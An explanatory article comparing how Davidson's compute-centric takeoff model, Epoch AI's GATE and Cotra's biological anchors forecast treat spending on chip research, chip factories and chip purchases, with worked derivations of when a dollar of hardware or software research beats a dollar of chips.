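# How AI growth models divide investment between chip research, chip factories and chip purchases

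## The spending decision and three ways to model it

An economic growth model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a simulation that links the computing power available to AI developers with the share of the world's work that AI can do. Researchers use such models to estimate when AI might be able to do most jobs, and how fast the economy would grow until then. A society can get more computing power by buying chips, building factories that make chips, or paying for research that makes later chips better. Modelers have to decide how much is spent on each, and the forecast dates depend partly on that decision.

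Two models treat the spending decision in detail. Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presented the Full Takeoff Model (the takeoff model). He wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In March 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) and a technical paper about it, *GATE* (2025).

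### The investment loop

Both models contain what Epoch AI's documentation for GATE calls an automation feedback loop. Developers spend money on computing power. They use part of it to train AI systems and the rest to run them. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power left for running the systems determines how many copies can work at once. Epoch AI treats these copies as "digital workers" that add to the human workforce. More workers produce more output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power.

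The same loop can describe a single company if the firm's revenue replaces national output (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). That paper also includes a parallel loop in which a growing economy generates more training data. The takeoff model and GATE both omit data, so progress in them depends only on computing power and software.

The loop does not necessarily produce runaway growth, because the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the value of those it can. A faster oven, for example, does little for a bakery that lacks people to knead the dough. In a simplified version of his model, Davidson estimates that automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between two and eight, with eight as the limit given an unlimited supply of AI workers.

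The unit of computing work is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Hardware price-performance, written *H* in GATE, is the amount of computing that a dollar of chips delivers, in FLOP per year per dollar. *GATE* calculates a starting value from Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about 30,000 dollars and performs roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. This excludes the cost of buildings, cooling, networking and power. Better software lets developers get the same result from fewer operations, so both models multiply physical computing power by software efficiency to get effective compute.

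### What the money buys, and when it pays off

GATE divides each year's gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces, among five uses:

$$L c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y$$

Here *Y* is output and *Lc* is total consumption, the number of people times consumption per person. The four investments are compute hardware (*I_Q*), hardware research (*I_H*), software research (*I_S*) and ordinary capital (*I_K*). Compute hardware combines chips, data centers and chip factories, although chips and factories pay off on quite different schedules.

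Chip purchases pay off sooner than chip research or factories because chips add computing power as soon as they are installed. They also lose value quickly, and *GATE* uses a depreciation rate of about 30 percent a year to cover both breakdowns and obsolescence. At that rate, a developer who stopped buying chips would lose more than half of its stock's computing power within three years.

A chip factory, or fab, adds computing power only indirectly, by raising the number of chips that buyers can get each year. This takes time because construction lasts 1.6 to 2.2 years, according to an estimate cited in *GATE*. Until new fabs open, part of any sudden increase in chip spending goes toward higher costs per chip.

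Hardware research has a less direct effect because it raises *H* only for chips that nobody has bought yet. A developer who never buys chips again gains nothing from a breakthrough, but the knowledge does not wear out as chips do. Software research, by contrast, produces better algorithms, which get more out of every chip already installed as well as every future one.

Doubling software efficiency adds more effective compute than doubling hardware price-performance, *H*, because it also improves the chips a developer already owns. Suppose a developer owns a billion dollars' worth of chips at the H100's price-performance, which gives 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and is about to spend a second billion. If hardware research has doubled *H* in the meantime, the second purchase adds 2 × 10²⁷, for a total of 3 × 10²⁷. If software efficiency has doubled instead, the second purchase adds only 10²⁷, but the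 doubling applies to both purchases, so effective compute is 4 × 10²⁷. Both totals ignore depreciation. The proportional gap narrows as new purchases grow relative to the old stock, so hardware research is worth most to an economy that expects to buy far more chips than it now has.

Ordinary capital means buildings and equipment other than AI hardware. It raises output directly, and digital workers need it as much as human workers do. Consumption benefits people immediately but adds nothing to future output. In GATE, investment has value only because it lets people consume more later.

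### Why the split moves the forecast date

Davidson writes the effective compute in the largest training run as a product of three terms:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three terms therefore add up, and each depends on a different budget. Software research raises the first term, hardware research the second, and purchases of computing power the third. To predict when AI will reach some milestone, a forecaster estimates how many orders of magnitude more effective compute it needs and divides that number by the combined growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

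Davidson's best guess is that a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, separates AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them. At half an order of magnitude a year, a rough average he calculates for human investment alone, closing this gap would take eight years. Chip price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years contributes about 0.12 of the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If it doubled twice as fast and nothing else changed, closing the gap would take about six and a half years.

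If the money for extra chip research comes out of the budget for buying chips, developers have less computing power this year in exchange for cheaper computing power later. This may delay milestones that are close and bring distant ones forward. If chip factories are already running at capacity, moving a dollar from research to chip purchases buys little extra computing power.

### Extrapolation: the biological anchors forecast of 2020

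The simplest approach leaves research budgets out of the calculation. A forecaster measures how fast chip price-performance has risen and assumes it will keep rising at about that speed.

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, did this in a draft report known as biological anchors, which dominated discussion of AI forecasts in the early 2020s. She released the draft in 2020 and warned that its numbers were still in flux. Cotra asked in what year a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the amount of computing needed from biology, for example from the computing power of the human brain. She estimated how much a developer could afford by separately projecting the price of computing, willingness to spend, and the efficiency of algorithms.

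According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest country, after which it could rise only as fast as GDP. Cotra based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. *Transformative AI and Compute* recounts that these cost around 0.5 percent of American GDP for four years, and that Cotra allowed twice that share because AI would be worth more, both economically and strategically. In Davidson's model, spending growth slows to 3 percent a year at about 200 billion dollars.

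Under these two assumptions, spending that has reached its ceiling grows by about a third over the next ten years, while price-performance rises sixteenfold if the trend has not begun to level off. Nearly all further growth in physical computing power therefore comes from better chips. The model does not tie chip improvement to any budget, so doubling the world's spending on chip research, or ending it, would not change the forecast.

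Cotra had reasons for expecting the trend to last. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports her sketch of how price-performance could rise about 144-fold in roughly 20 years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from chip designs suited to AI, and three factors of 2 from cheaper production and pricing. That is a doubling about every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the trend she used. One of the factors of 2 comes from chipmakers spreading their research costs over a longer period as improvement slows. The sketch therefore treats research spending as an overhead in the price of a chip and has no equation linking a larger research budget to better chips. Cotra considered the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

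Cotra's forecast has held up better than she feared. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it with data from 2020 to 2025 and finds its assumptions about spending and price-performance fairly close. The large error was in software. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. This accounts for most of the gap between the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that she and Davidson expected and the 10.7-fold growth that occurred. It also largely explains why her median date of about 2050 now looks too late.

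Five years of close agreement are decent evidence for extrapolating hardware trends over short periods. But they are little evidence of what would happen if chip research suddenly grew several times faster than before, which the investment loop can cause.

### Preset rules and optimization

Both later models build on Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson and Epoch AI kept her method for estimating how much computing the most capable AI requires. They changed the supply side so that price-performance rises in response to spending on hardware research.

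Davidson sets spending by rule. Each budget grows at a rate he chose in advance, and the rates step up once AI can do enough of the economy's work. His median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, against 2053 for biological anchors with the same computing requirements. He attributes the ten-year difference to larger spending on training runs, AI's help with research and the economy, and the use of large amounts of computing power to run AI systems. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of the supply side and doesn't isolate the effect of chip research.

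Epoch AI's GATE model sets the budgets by optimization. A social planner, an imagined single decision-maker, divides the whole economy's output to maximize people's welfare over time.

The three approaches respond differently when an assumption changes. Suppose each dollar of chip research turns out to be twice as productive as people had thought. An extrapolated forecast stays the same unless the forecaster redraws the trend. In the takeoff model, chips improve faster, but the research budget still follows its rule, so it changes only if faster progress brings the step-up forward or enlarges the economy. In GATE, the planner can also change the division of spending, moving money into or out of research.

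This flexibility depends on a central planner who does not exist in reality. *GATE* justifies the planner as a way to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for chips and AI services work, but acknowledges that this choice leaves out races between firms, market power, and prices, wages and interest rates that could be checked against data. A modeler can instead base preset rules on how industries have actually expanded, but nothing in the model corrects a rule that has started to produce wasteful spending.

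In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts of what would follow if the assumptions and parameter values held, not as its own predictions. It recommends using the model to study the broad, qualitative dynamics of automation and calls the quantitative output much less reliable. Some of the numbers may be artifacts of the software that searches for the best plan, so users who get a strange result can check whether it persists when they change the settings slightly.

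With the default settings, GATE's planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI development, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), lists this among the model's unrealistic predictions and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI can replace human labor in every task without robots or other extra equipment. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 still listed fitting the model to real-world data as work to be done. A modeler could add bottlenecks until the investment looks plausible, but Epoch AI noted in a later commentary that the more bottlenecks are added, the harder it is to tell whether the results come from the model or from the modeler's choices.

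## Theory: when a dollar of chip research is worth more than a dollar of chips

Hardware research improves only chips bought later, so the sensible research budget today depends on how much computing people will buy in the future. A discovery that makes chips 1 percent cheaper saves $2 billion a year if the world spends $200 billion a year on computing, and $100 billion if it spends $10 trillion. GATE includes an explicit equation for how research spending improves chips. With a little further algebra, we can use it to estimate when a dollar of research becomes worth more than a dollar of chips.

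### GATE's research equation

GATE adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta \, H^{-\phi} \, I_H^{\,\lambda} \, \Lambda(H), \qquad \Lambda(H) = \frac{\log H^{\max} - \log H}{\log H^{\max} - \log H_0}$$

The left side is the growth rate of hardware price-performance. *GATE* gives these default values for the terms on the right:

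| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | hardware price-performance | starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar (*H*₀) |
| *I_H* | yearly spending on hardware research | starts at 100 billion dollars |
| λ | how strongly growth responds to research spending | 0.14 |
| φ | how much harder progress becomes as chips improve | 0.0769 |
| θ | constant that fits the equation to current growth | 0.192 |
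| Λ | slowdown near the physical ceiling | 1 at the start, 0 at 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar (*H*^max) |

Epoch AI chose θ so that *H* initially grows at a continuous rate of 27.5 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles about every 2.5 years.

The exponent λ determines how much extra research spending raises growth. Increasing the research budget tenfold multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.14, or 1.38, which raises it from 27.5 percent to only about 38 percent. Doubling the growth rate would take about 140 times the budget, or 14 trillion dollars a year, which is more than an eighth of the world's annual output.

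A positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The effect is mild by default: when *H* doubles, growth falls by about 5 percent of its previous value. The ceiling has a slightly larger effect. It is 100,000 times the starting value, and each tenfold improvement removes a fifth of the original growth rate. If the budget stays the same, the two effects together cut growth from 27.5 percent to about 18 percent by the time chips are ten times better than at the start. Restoring the original rate would then take about 17 times the original budget.

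Epoch AI derived the ceiling from an estimate of the most operations today's type of chip could ever perform per unit of energy. It assumed that electricity becomes ten times cheaper and that each chip lasts ten years. The calculation uses the energy efficiency of 4-bit arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, the paper's figures would put the ceiling nearer to 10²² than 10²³, which is still well within *GATE*'s range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

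### The balance point

Neither GATE nor the takeoff model states a simple rule for how much hardware research is enough, so this section uses a simplified one. It assumes that one buyer pays for all the research and buys all the chips, and it leaves out adjustment costs (the extra cost of expanding quickly).

Suppose the buyer adds a billion dollars to a research budget of 100 billion for one year. The budget rises by 1 percent, so growth rises by 0.14 percent of its value. Since growth is 27.5 percent, *H* ends the year about 0.0385 percent higher than it would have been. From then on, the same amount of computing costs the buyer about that much less. This saves 77 million dollars a year if compute spending is 200 billion, and 3.9 billion dollars a year if it is 10 trillion. The extra research would take decades to pay for itself in the first case, if it ever did, and little more than three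 months in the second.

The buyer has to discount these savings for two reasons. The first is interest, because a dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. The second is that the lead in *H* shrinks. Better chips make further progress slightly harder, through φ, and bring the ceiling slightly closer. Progress after the discovery is therefore a little slower than it would have been, and the path without the extra research gradually catches up. At the default starting values, the lead shrinks at a yearly rate of

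$$d = g_H\left(\phi + \frac{1}{\ln(H^{\max}/H_0)}\right) = 0.275 \times (0.077 + 0.087) \approx 0.045$$

where *g_H* is the growth rate of *H*. At 4.5 percent a year, half of the original lead is left after about 15 years.

A buyer who has chosen a sensible number of chips gets a dollar's worth of computing from the last dollar spent on them. Research is the better use of money as long as an extra dollar of it saves more than a dollar. The two are equal when

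$$I_H = \lambda \, g_H \int_0^\infty e^{-(r+d)t}\, X(t)\, dt$$

where *X* is yearly compute spending and *r* is the interest rate. The integral adds up all future compute spending, counting later years for less. In words, research spending should equal λ times the growth rate of *H* times the discounted value of future compute spending.

With an interest rate of 5 percent and flat compute spending, the integral is about 10.5 times the yearly bill. Multiplying by 0.14 and 0.275 gives a research budget of 0.4 times the bill, or about 80 billion dollars for a bill of 200 billion. The starting budget of 100 billion would therefore be slightly too large, because the extra billion would save only about 810 million dollars in total after discounting. The starting budget would be the right size if the flat bill were roughly 250 billion.

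If compute spending instead grows by 20 percent a year for ten years and then levels off, research worth about 1.8 times the initial bill pays for itself. This treats 20 percent as a continuous rate, so spending rises 7.4-fold over the decade. If 20 percent is the increase from one year to the next, spending rises 6.2-fold and the multiple is about 1.6. Both multiples assume that the growth of *H* stays at 27.5 percent. If the larger research budget also speeds up progress, the 1.8 rises only to about 1.9.

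Growth of 20 percent is slow by the standards of leading AI companies. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars for the third quarter, growing fourfold a year. That pace cannot last for ten years, since it would multiply spending by a million. But if the whole market quadrupled its spending each year for two years and then stopped growing, the rule would justify a research budget of nearly six times the initial bill. Most of that comes from the years after growth stops, when the bill is 16 times its initial size.

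The physical ceiling matters much less than the path of spending. If spending stays flat, the answer is 0.4, and varying the ceiling across GATE's whole range only moves it between 0.35 and 0.44.

### Fast growth raises the interest rate

A 5 percent interest rate suits an economy in which consumption per person is not growing. GATE's planner values an extra dollar less when people are richer, so expected growth makes future savings less attractive. The planner maximizes

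$$\int_0^\infty u(c)\, e^{-(\beta - g_L)t}\, dt, \qquad u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

where *c* is consumption per person, *u* is the well-being that a person gets from it, *g_L* is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future simply because it is later, 5 percent by default. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only about 37 percent as much to people who consume twice as much.

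Maximizing this expression leads to a standard result in economics:

$$r = \beta + \eta \times \text{growth of consumption per person}$$

The planner's interest rate is about 8 percent when growth is 2 percent, but it is far higher at the growth rates GATE produces. In a June 2025 commentary, Epoch AI reported that the model's default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, a figure it considers extremely unlikely to be correct. Even with all three of the model's optional brakes on growth turned on, the economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. If consumption per person grows as fast as the economy, the planner's interest rate is about 22 percent at 12 percent growth and 38 percent at 23 percent growth.

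These rates greatly reduce the research budget that the balance rule supports, expressed here as a multiple of the current compute bill:

| Path of compute spending | 5% interest | 22% interest | 38% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Grows 20% a year for ten years, then flat | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

A fast-growing economy would probably also buy much more computing, which raises the justified research budget. But this fully offsets the opposing effect only if compute spending grows faster than consumption. The justified budget is about 0.26 times the current bill if both grow at 12 percent indefinitely, and about 0.19 times if both grow at 23 percent. To keep the ratio at 0.4, compute spending must grow 1.45 times as fast as consumption per person, because η is 1.45. A boom therefore strengthens the case for chip research only if the economy is shifting heavily towards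 computing.

### The gain from waiting

Chips also cost more to hold when interest rates are high. Someone who buys a chip now instead of later gives up interest on the money, loses part of the chip to wear, and misses the fall in price. At a 5 percent interest rate, the yearly cost of holding a dollar's worth of chips is

$$\underbrace{5\%}_{\text{interest}} + \underbrace{30\%}_{\text{wear}} + \underbrace{27.5\%}_{\text{fall in price per FLOP}} = 62.5\%$$

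This is also a continuous rate. Over a full year, the cost is about 49 cents per dollar of chips, because each month's losses apply to a value that has already shrunk. Buying now is better than waiting only if the chips earn more than that during the year, after the cost of power and staff.

*GATE*'s 30 percent depreciation rate should be added to the rate at which chip prices fall, even though *GATE* describes it as covering obsolescence as well as wear. The 30 percent figure is based only on breakdowns. Epoch AI took it from a study of the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. In GATE's equations, surviving chips keep their full speed and obsolescence appears only as the falling price of replacements, so adding the two rates does not count obsolescence twice.

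Raising the interest rate from 5 to 22 percent increases the holding cost by a little more than a quarter, from 62.5 to about 80 percent, but cuts the justified research budget for a flat bill by almost two-thirds. A higher rate discourages research much more than chip purchases because chips deliver most of their value in the first few years.

A planner who expects a burst of chip progress also has a reason to postpone some purchases until after it. If a tenfold increase in the research budget raised the growth of *H* to 38 percent, the holding cost at 5 percent interest would rise to 73 percent.

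Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out an early version of this argument in a tongue-in-cheek paper that took them two days to write. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a researcher with a fixed budget and one long calculation to run. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take *N* months on today's machine, and the researcher waits *s* months before buying, it finishes after

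$$s + N \times 2^{-s/18} \text{ months}$$

Waiting makes the calculation finish sooner only if *N* exceeds 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Shorter calculations finish soonest if they start at once. Longer ones finish soonest if the researcher waits until the machines then for sale could do the calculation in about 26 months. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year before starting.

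At GATE's slower rate of progress, the threshold rises to about 3.6 years. Waiting for better chips would therefore never make an AI training run of a few months finish sooner. But the astronomers assume a researcher who cares only about the finishing date, gets nothing from partial results, and can buy only once. A company that rents out its chips or sells AI services earns money from the first day, so comparing yearly earnings with the holding cost is a better guide to its decision.

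Slower progress also weakens the case for replacing machines that still work. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) drew this conclusion for scientific computing, where upgrading every two years had once made sense.

### Hardware gains reach new chips, software gains reach all of them

The balance rule counts only future purchases, whereas a rule for software research would have to count installed chips as well. The difference is visible in GATE's equation for effective compute, *C*:

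$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - \delta C + I_q H S$$

Here *S* is software efficiency, δ is the 30 percent rate of wear, and *I_q* is compute spending minus adjustment costs. The first term multiplies the growth of software efficiency by the entire existing stock. Hardware price-performance appears only in the last term, which describes newly bought chips.

This creates a delay that depends on how quickly new chips replace old ones. Suppose compute spending is flat and *H* grows by 27.5 percent a year. A 1 percent improvement in *H* has no effect on the first day. If the lead did not gradually shrink, the improvement would raise effective compute by 0.44 percent after one year and 0.82 percent after three. A 1 percent improvement in software raises effective compute by the full 1 percent immediately. The economist Ben Golub, in a review of GATE that Epoch AI published, considered this distinction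 central to investment and knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

If both kinds of improvement lasted forever, a patient buyer would value a software gain only slightly more than an equal hardware gain. A 1 percent software gain would be worth as much as a 1 percent hardware gain plus 1 percent of the replacement value of the installed chips. With flat spending of 200 billion dollars a year, the installed chips would cost about 350 billion to replace. Future purchases, discounted at 5 percent, are worth 4 trillion, so the software gain is only about 9 percent more valuable. At a 38 percent discount rate, those purchases are worth only about 520 billion, and the software gain is about two-thirds more valuable.

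However, GATE's default settings also make a lead in software fade faster than a lead in hardware. For software, φ is 0.32 instead of 0.0769, the ceiling is only 10,000 times the starting level, and growth starts at 70 percent a year. By the same formula as before, a software lead shrinks by about 30 percent a year and halves in a little over two years, while a hardware lead shrinks by 4.5 percent a year. So although a software discovery in GATE reaches more chips than a hardware discovery, it mostly brings forward progress that would soon have happened anyway.

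Software research nevertheless starts from a much smaller budget, 5 billion dollars a year against 100 billion for hardware research. An extra billion raises software efficiency by about 1.8 percent, while the same increase in hardware research raises chip efficiency by 0.04 percent. With a flat compute bill of 200 billion and 5 percent interest, the extra billion saves roughly 11 billion dollars in total if spent on software research, even though the lead shrinks quickly, and about 0.8 billion if spent on hardware research. A buyer would fund software first and turn to hardware only after software budgets had grown several times over.

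### A buyer gains only in proportion to its purchases

In reality, many companies buy chips, and each benefits from research that the others pay for. If a company that makes a fifth of all purchases funds a discovery that makes everyone's chips cheaper, it gets a fifth of the total savings. On a world compute bill of 200 billion dollars, the company would save about 15 million of the 77 million dollars a year from the earlier example.

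Five such companies would together spend about a fifth of the research budget that is best for all of them, because each would weigh the cost of another dollar against only its own share of the savings. With a flat bill and 5 percent interest, they would spend at most 16 billion dollars a year between them, instead of about 80 billion.

A chipmaker can do better than this because it sells to every buyer. It can charge more for a better chip, and so collect part of what its customers save, as long as competitors cannot copy the improvement. Contracts and patents can have a similar effect. The one-fifth rule therefore applies most directly to buyers that fund research without selling the results.

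GATE's planner counts the savings of all buyers, which *GATE* acknowledges could put modeled research well above what a market would produce. The optional R&D wedge is meant to correct for this by making research look less productive to the planner. In his review, Golub noted that the planner's choices would otherwise match those of a sufficiently complete market.

He also questioned whether companies do too little research overall. Where one winner can take most of a market, they may overspend on research to secure monopoly profits. They also have little reason to consider the risks that AI creates for other people. The one-fifth calculation counts only the savings from cheaper computing. Buyers would underfund research relative to those savings, but the calculation doesn't settle whether society would be better off with more research.

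### How well the numbers fit together

In the balance rule, the research budget is proportional to λ, so this exponent matters more than φ or the ceiling. Epoch AI reached its estimate of 0.14 for λ in several steps, which are not entirely consistent with each other.

Davidson's report gives 5.2 for the ratio of λ to φ in chip research, and work on the chess program Stockfish gives 0.4 for λ. Dividing 0.4 by 5.2 gives the 0.0769 that *GATE* uses for φ. Epoch AI then multiplied λ by 0.35, which lowered it to 0.14, but left φ unchanged. This reduced the ratio in the finished model from 5.2 to about 1.8.

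This ratio is the long-run return to research. If the research budget grows at a steady rate, *H* eventually grows at that rate multiplied by the ratio, as long as *H* is far from the ceiling. A research budget that grows by 10 percent a year would support chip progress of 18 percent a year with a ratio of 1.8, and 52 percent with a ratio of 5.2.

The factor of 0.35 converts money into research labor. When budgets rise quickly, part of the money goes into higher pay because employers are competing for a limited number of qualified people. With an elasticity of 0.35, a tenfold budget buys only about 2.2 times as much research labor (10^0.35), and each unit of labor costs about 4.5 times as much. Raising 2.2 to the power of 0.4 gives the same 1.38-fold increase in growth as before. Without this adjustment, ten times the budget would raise the growth of *H* to about 69 percent, and a flat compute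 bill would justify a research budget of about 1.2 times the bill instead of 0.4 times.

There is good evidence for the mechanism. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Austan Goolsbee, 1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields related to defense. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of researchers responds slowly to higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of research policy's effectiveness might be 30 to 50 percent too high. That would correspond to an elasticity of about 0.7, twice the value in GATE. GATE's lower value may still be reasonable for much larger and faster increases than those Goolsbee studied, but *GATE* cites no measurement for it.

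Multiplying the 5.2 by 0.35 to get a long-run return on money of 1.8 makes sense if the 5.2 describes how chips respond to the amount of research labor. If it already describes the response to money, the adjustment counts rising pay twice, and φ should have fallen along with λ. Epoch AI's online documentation describes the inputs behind the 5.2 as real dollars and lists the 5.2 beside a λ of 0.14, which would imply a φ of about 0.027. The documentation and the technical paper therefore describe models with different long-run behavior.

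With the lower φ, a research budget needs to grow by only about 5 percent a year to offset the growing difficulty of research, compared with 15 percent in the paper's version. Offsetting the ceiling requires faster growth in both cases. The balance point moves less, because φ affects it only through the speed at which a lead shrinks. For a flat bill and 5 percent interest, the justified budget rises from 0.40 to 0.47 times the bill, and for the growing bill it rises from 1.8 to 2.3 times.

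The discrepancy matters more if AI systems take over chip research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that automated research can speed itself up when returns exceed one, and slows down when they are below one. Both 1.8 and 5.2 exceed one, but GATE's ceiling raises the threshold. If research inputs and *H* both grow tenfold, the growth rate of *H* falls from 27.5 to about 25 percent in the paper's version, but rises to between 28 and 29 percent with the φ implied by the documentation.

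The 0.4 at the start of the chain is also uncertain. It comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, who initiated GATE, and several colleagues. The paper explains why such exponents are hard to measure. In most fields, research inputs and results have both grown fairly steadily for decades. Researchers can get the ratio of λ to φ by comparing the two growth rates, finding, for example, that results grew a quarter as fast as inputs. But they can't tell from such data whether a sudden increase in inputs would have produced a large burst of progress that soon faded or a small one that lasted. To find out, they need periods in which inputs departed from their trend.

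The problem is severe even with long records. *Estimating Idea Production* finds a correlation of 0.974 between research inputs and results for US productivity from 1948 to 2014. By the paper's rule of thumb, a correlation that high means the 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, but the data were also consistent with zero, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity.

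Epoch AI relied on Stockfish because it had by far the best data, and says it uses the result as a weak anchor. Chess software is only loosely comparable to chip research, which depends on expensive factories and equipment as well as researchers' time. *GATE* therefore allows λ to range from 0.0625 to 1. With a flat compute bill, 5 percent interest and default settings otherwise, that range gives research budgets of about 0.2 to 2.9 times the compute bill.

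## Spending set by rule: the compute-centric takeoff model

In the takeoff model, each budget grows at a rate Davidson preset, and no buyer compares the value of a dollar spent on research with that of a dollar spent on chips. A budget's growth rate changes only when AI becomes capable enough to trigger faster growth, when the budget reaches a cap, or, mainly for chip purchases, when the world economy speeds up.

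*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core equations: one for producing goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labor and effective compute. At every step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and how many tasks AI can automate, and uses the equations' output to update capital, computing power and automation for the next step. The spending rules determine how large each equation's inputs are.

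### The wake-up trigger and the growth rates

Davidson expected governments and investors to underrate AI for some time and then "wake up" to its economic and strategic potential. In the model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the changes within a year. People earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so 6 percent is roughly $3 trillion worth of work.

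Before wake-up, the human labor and equipment that go into hardware research grow by about 4 percent a year. Afterwards, the rules are:

| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Human labor and equipment in hardware research | 17% a year (doubles about every 4 years) | 1% of GWP |
| Compute spending worldwide | 22% a year (doubles about every 3 years) | 10% of GWP |
| Share of the world's chips used in the largest training run | about threefold a year | 10% of chips |

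The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 17 percent adds 18.5 percent over a year. The last two caps together limit the largest training run to about 1 percent of GWP.

Davidson's summary caps spending on hardware research at 1 percent of GWP, but the longer *Takeoff speeds report* caps it at 3 percent, or about 2.5 trillion dollars. To get the higher figure, he compared the chip industry's research spending (70 billion dollars) with its revenue (550 billion) and applied a similar ratio to a future industry with revenue of 30 trillion. He then halved the result because the world spends only about 2 trillion on all research. If compute spending stops at 10 percent of GWP, today's ratio of research to revenue gives a research budget of about 1.3 percent of GWP, close to the summary's cap.

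### The evidence behind the rates

Davidson estimated how fast hardware research could grow by looking at fields that had suddenly received much more money. The main precedents in *Takeoff speeds report* come from the United States after the Second World War. Defense research grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and civilian research by 17 percent a year from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew by 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base.

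He also looked at companies facing high demand for chips. From 2016 to 2021, research spending grew by 17 percent a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and by 19 percent a year at Nvidia. At the chip manufacturer TSMC it grew by only 4 to 5 percent. These figures are weaker evidence than the postwar ones, because a company can hire researchers from its rivals without the field as a whole gaining any. Research fields have tended to grow by 2 to 10 percent a year.

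Davidson chose 17 percent because he expected very high demand and thought people could move into chip research from finance, physics and materials science. He would be surprised by a rate below 8 percent or above 35 percent. He describes all his spending estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data."

Davidson got the 22 percent figure for compute spending by averaging rough ranges drawn from TSMC's revenue growth, wartime munitions production and the time it takes to build a fab. The figure actually describes the number of chips produced. Davidson assumes that the price of a chip stays constant, so all increases in spending buy more chips and all improvements in price-performance come from better chips.

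He based his estimate of the share of chips in the largest training run on the years 2012 to 2018, when it grew at a continuous rate of roughly 150 percent a year. He expected engineering problems to slow this growth and guessed that the share would increase tenfold every two years, or about triple each year. The summary gives the continuous rate as 72 percent, but at that rate the share only doubles each year and takes 3.2 years to increase tenfold, compared with 2.1 years if it triples annually. At either rate, this rule only moves existing chips between uses and does not affect how much goes to research.

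### Five doublings of price-performance for each doubling of research

The model links research to chips through cumulative spending, meaning all the money ever spent on chip research, adjusted for inflation. Davidson divided the growth rate of price-performance by the growth rate of cumulative spending to get the return *r*:

| Period | Growth of price-performance | Growth of cumulative research | *r* |
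|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

He chose 5.2, the figure for graphics chips, which are the type most used for AI. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore doubles price-performance about five times. Returns were higher before 2008, and in the model they keep falling by the same amount for each tenfold improvement in price-performance, until they reach zero at the physical limit. If the limit is a millionfold improvement away, *r* falls to 2.6 once price-performance has improved a thousandfold.

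The estimate comes from comparing two trends, so it doesn't isolate the effect of research from anything else that made chips cheaper over the same years. It also uses data from periods when research grew by less than 10 percent a year, but Davidson applies it to growth of 17 percent, a rate the chip industry has not sustained in his data.

This is nearly the same equation that GATE uses. If price-performance is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, then

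$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = r \times \frac{\text{this year's research}}{\text{cumulative research}} \;\propto\; I_H \, H^{-1/r}$$

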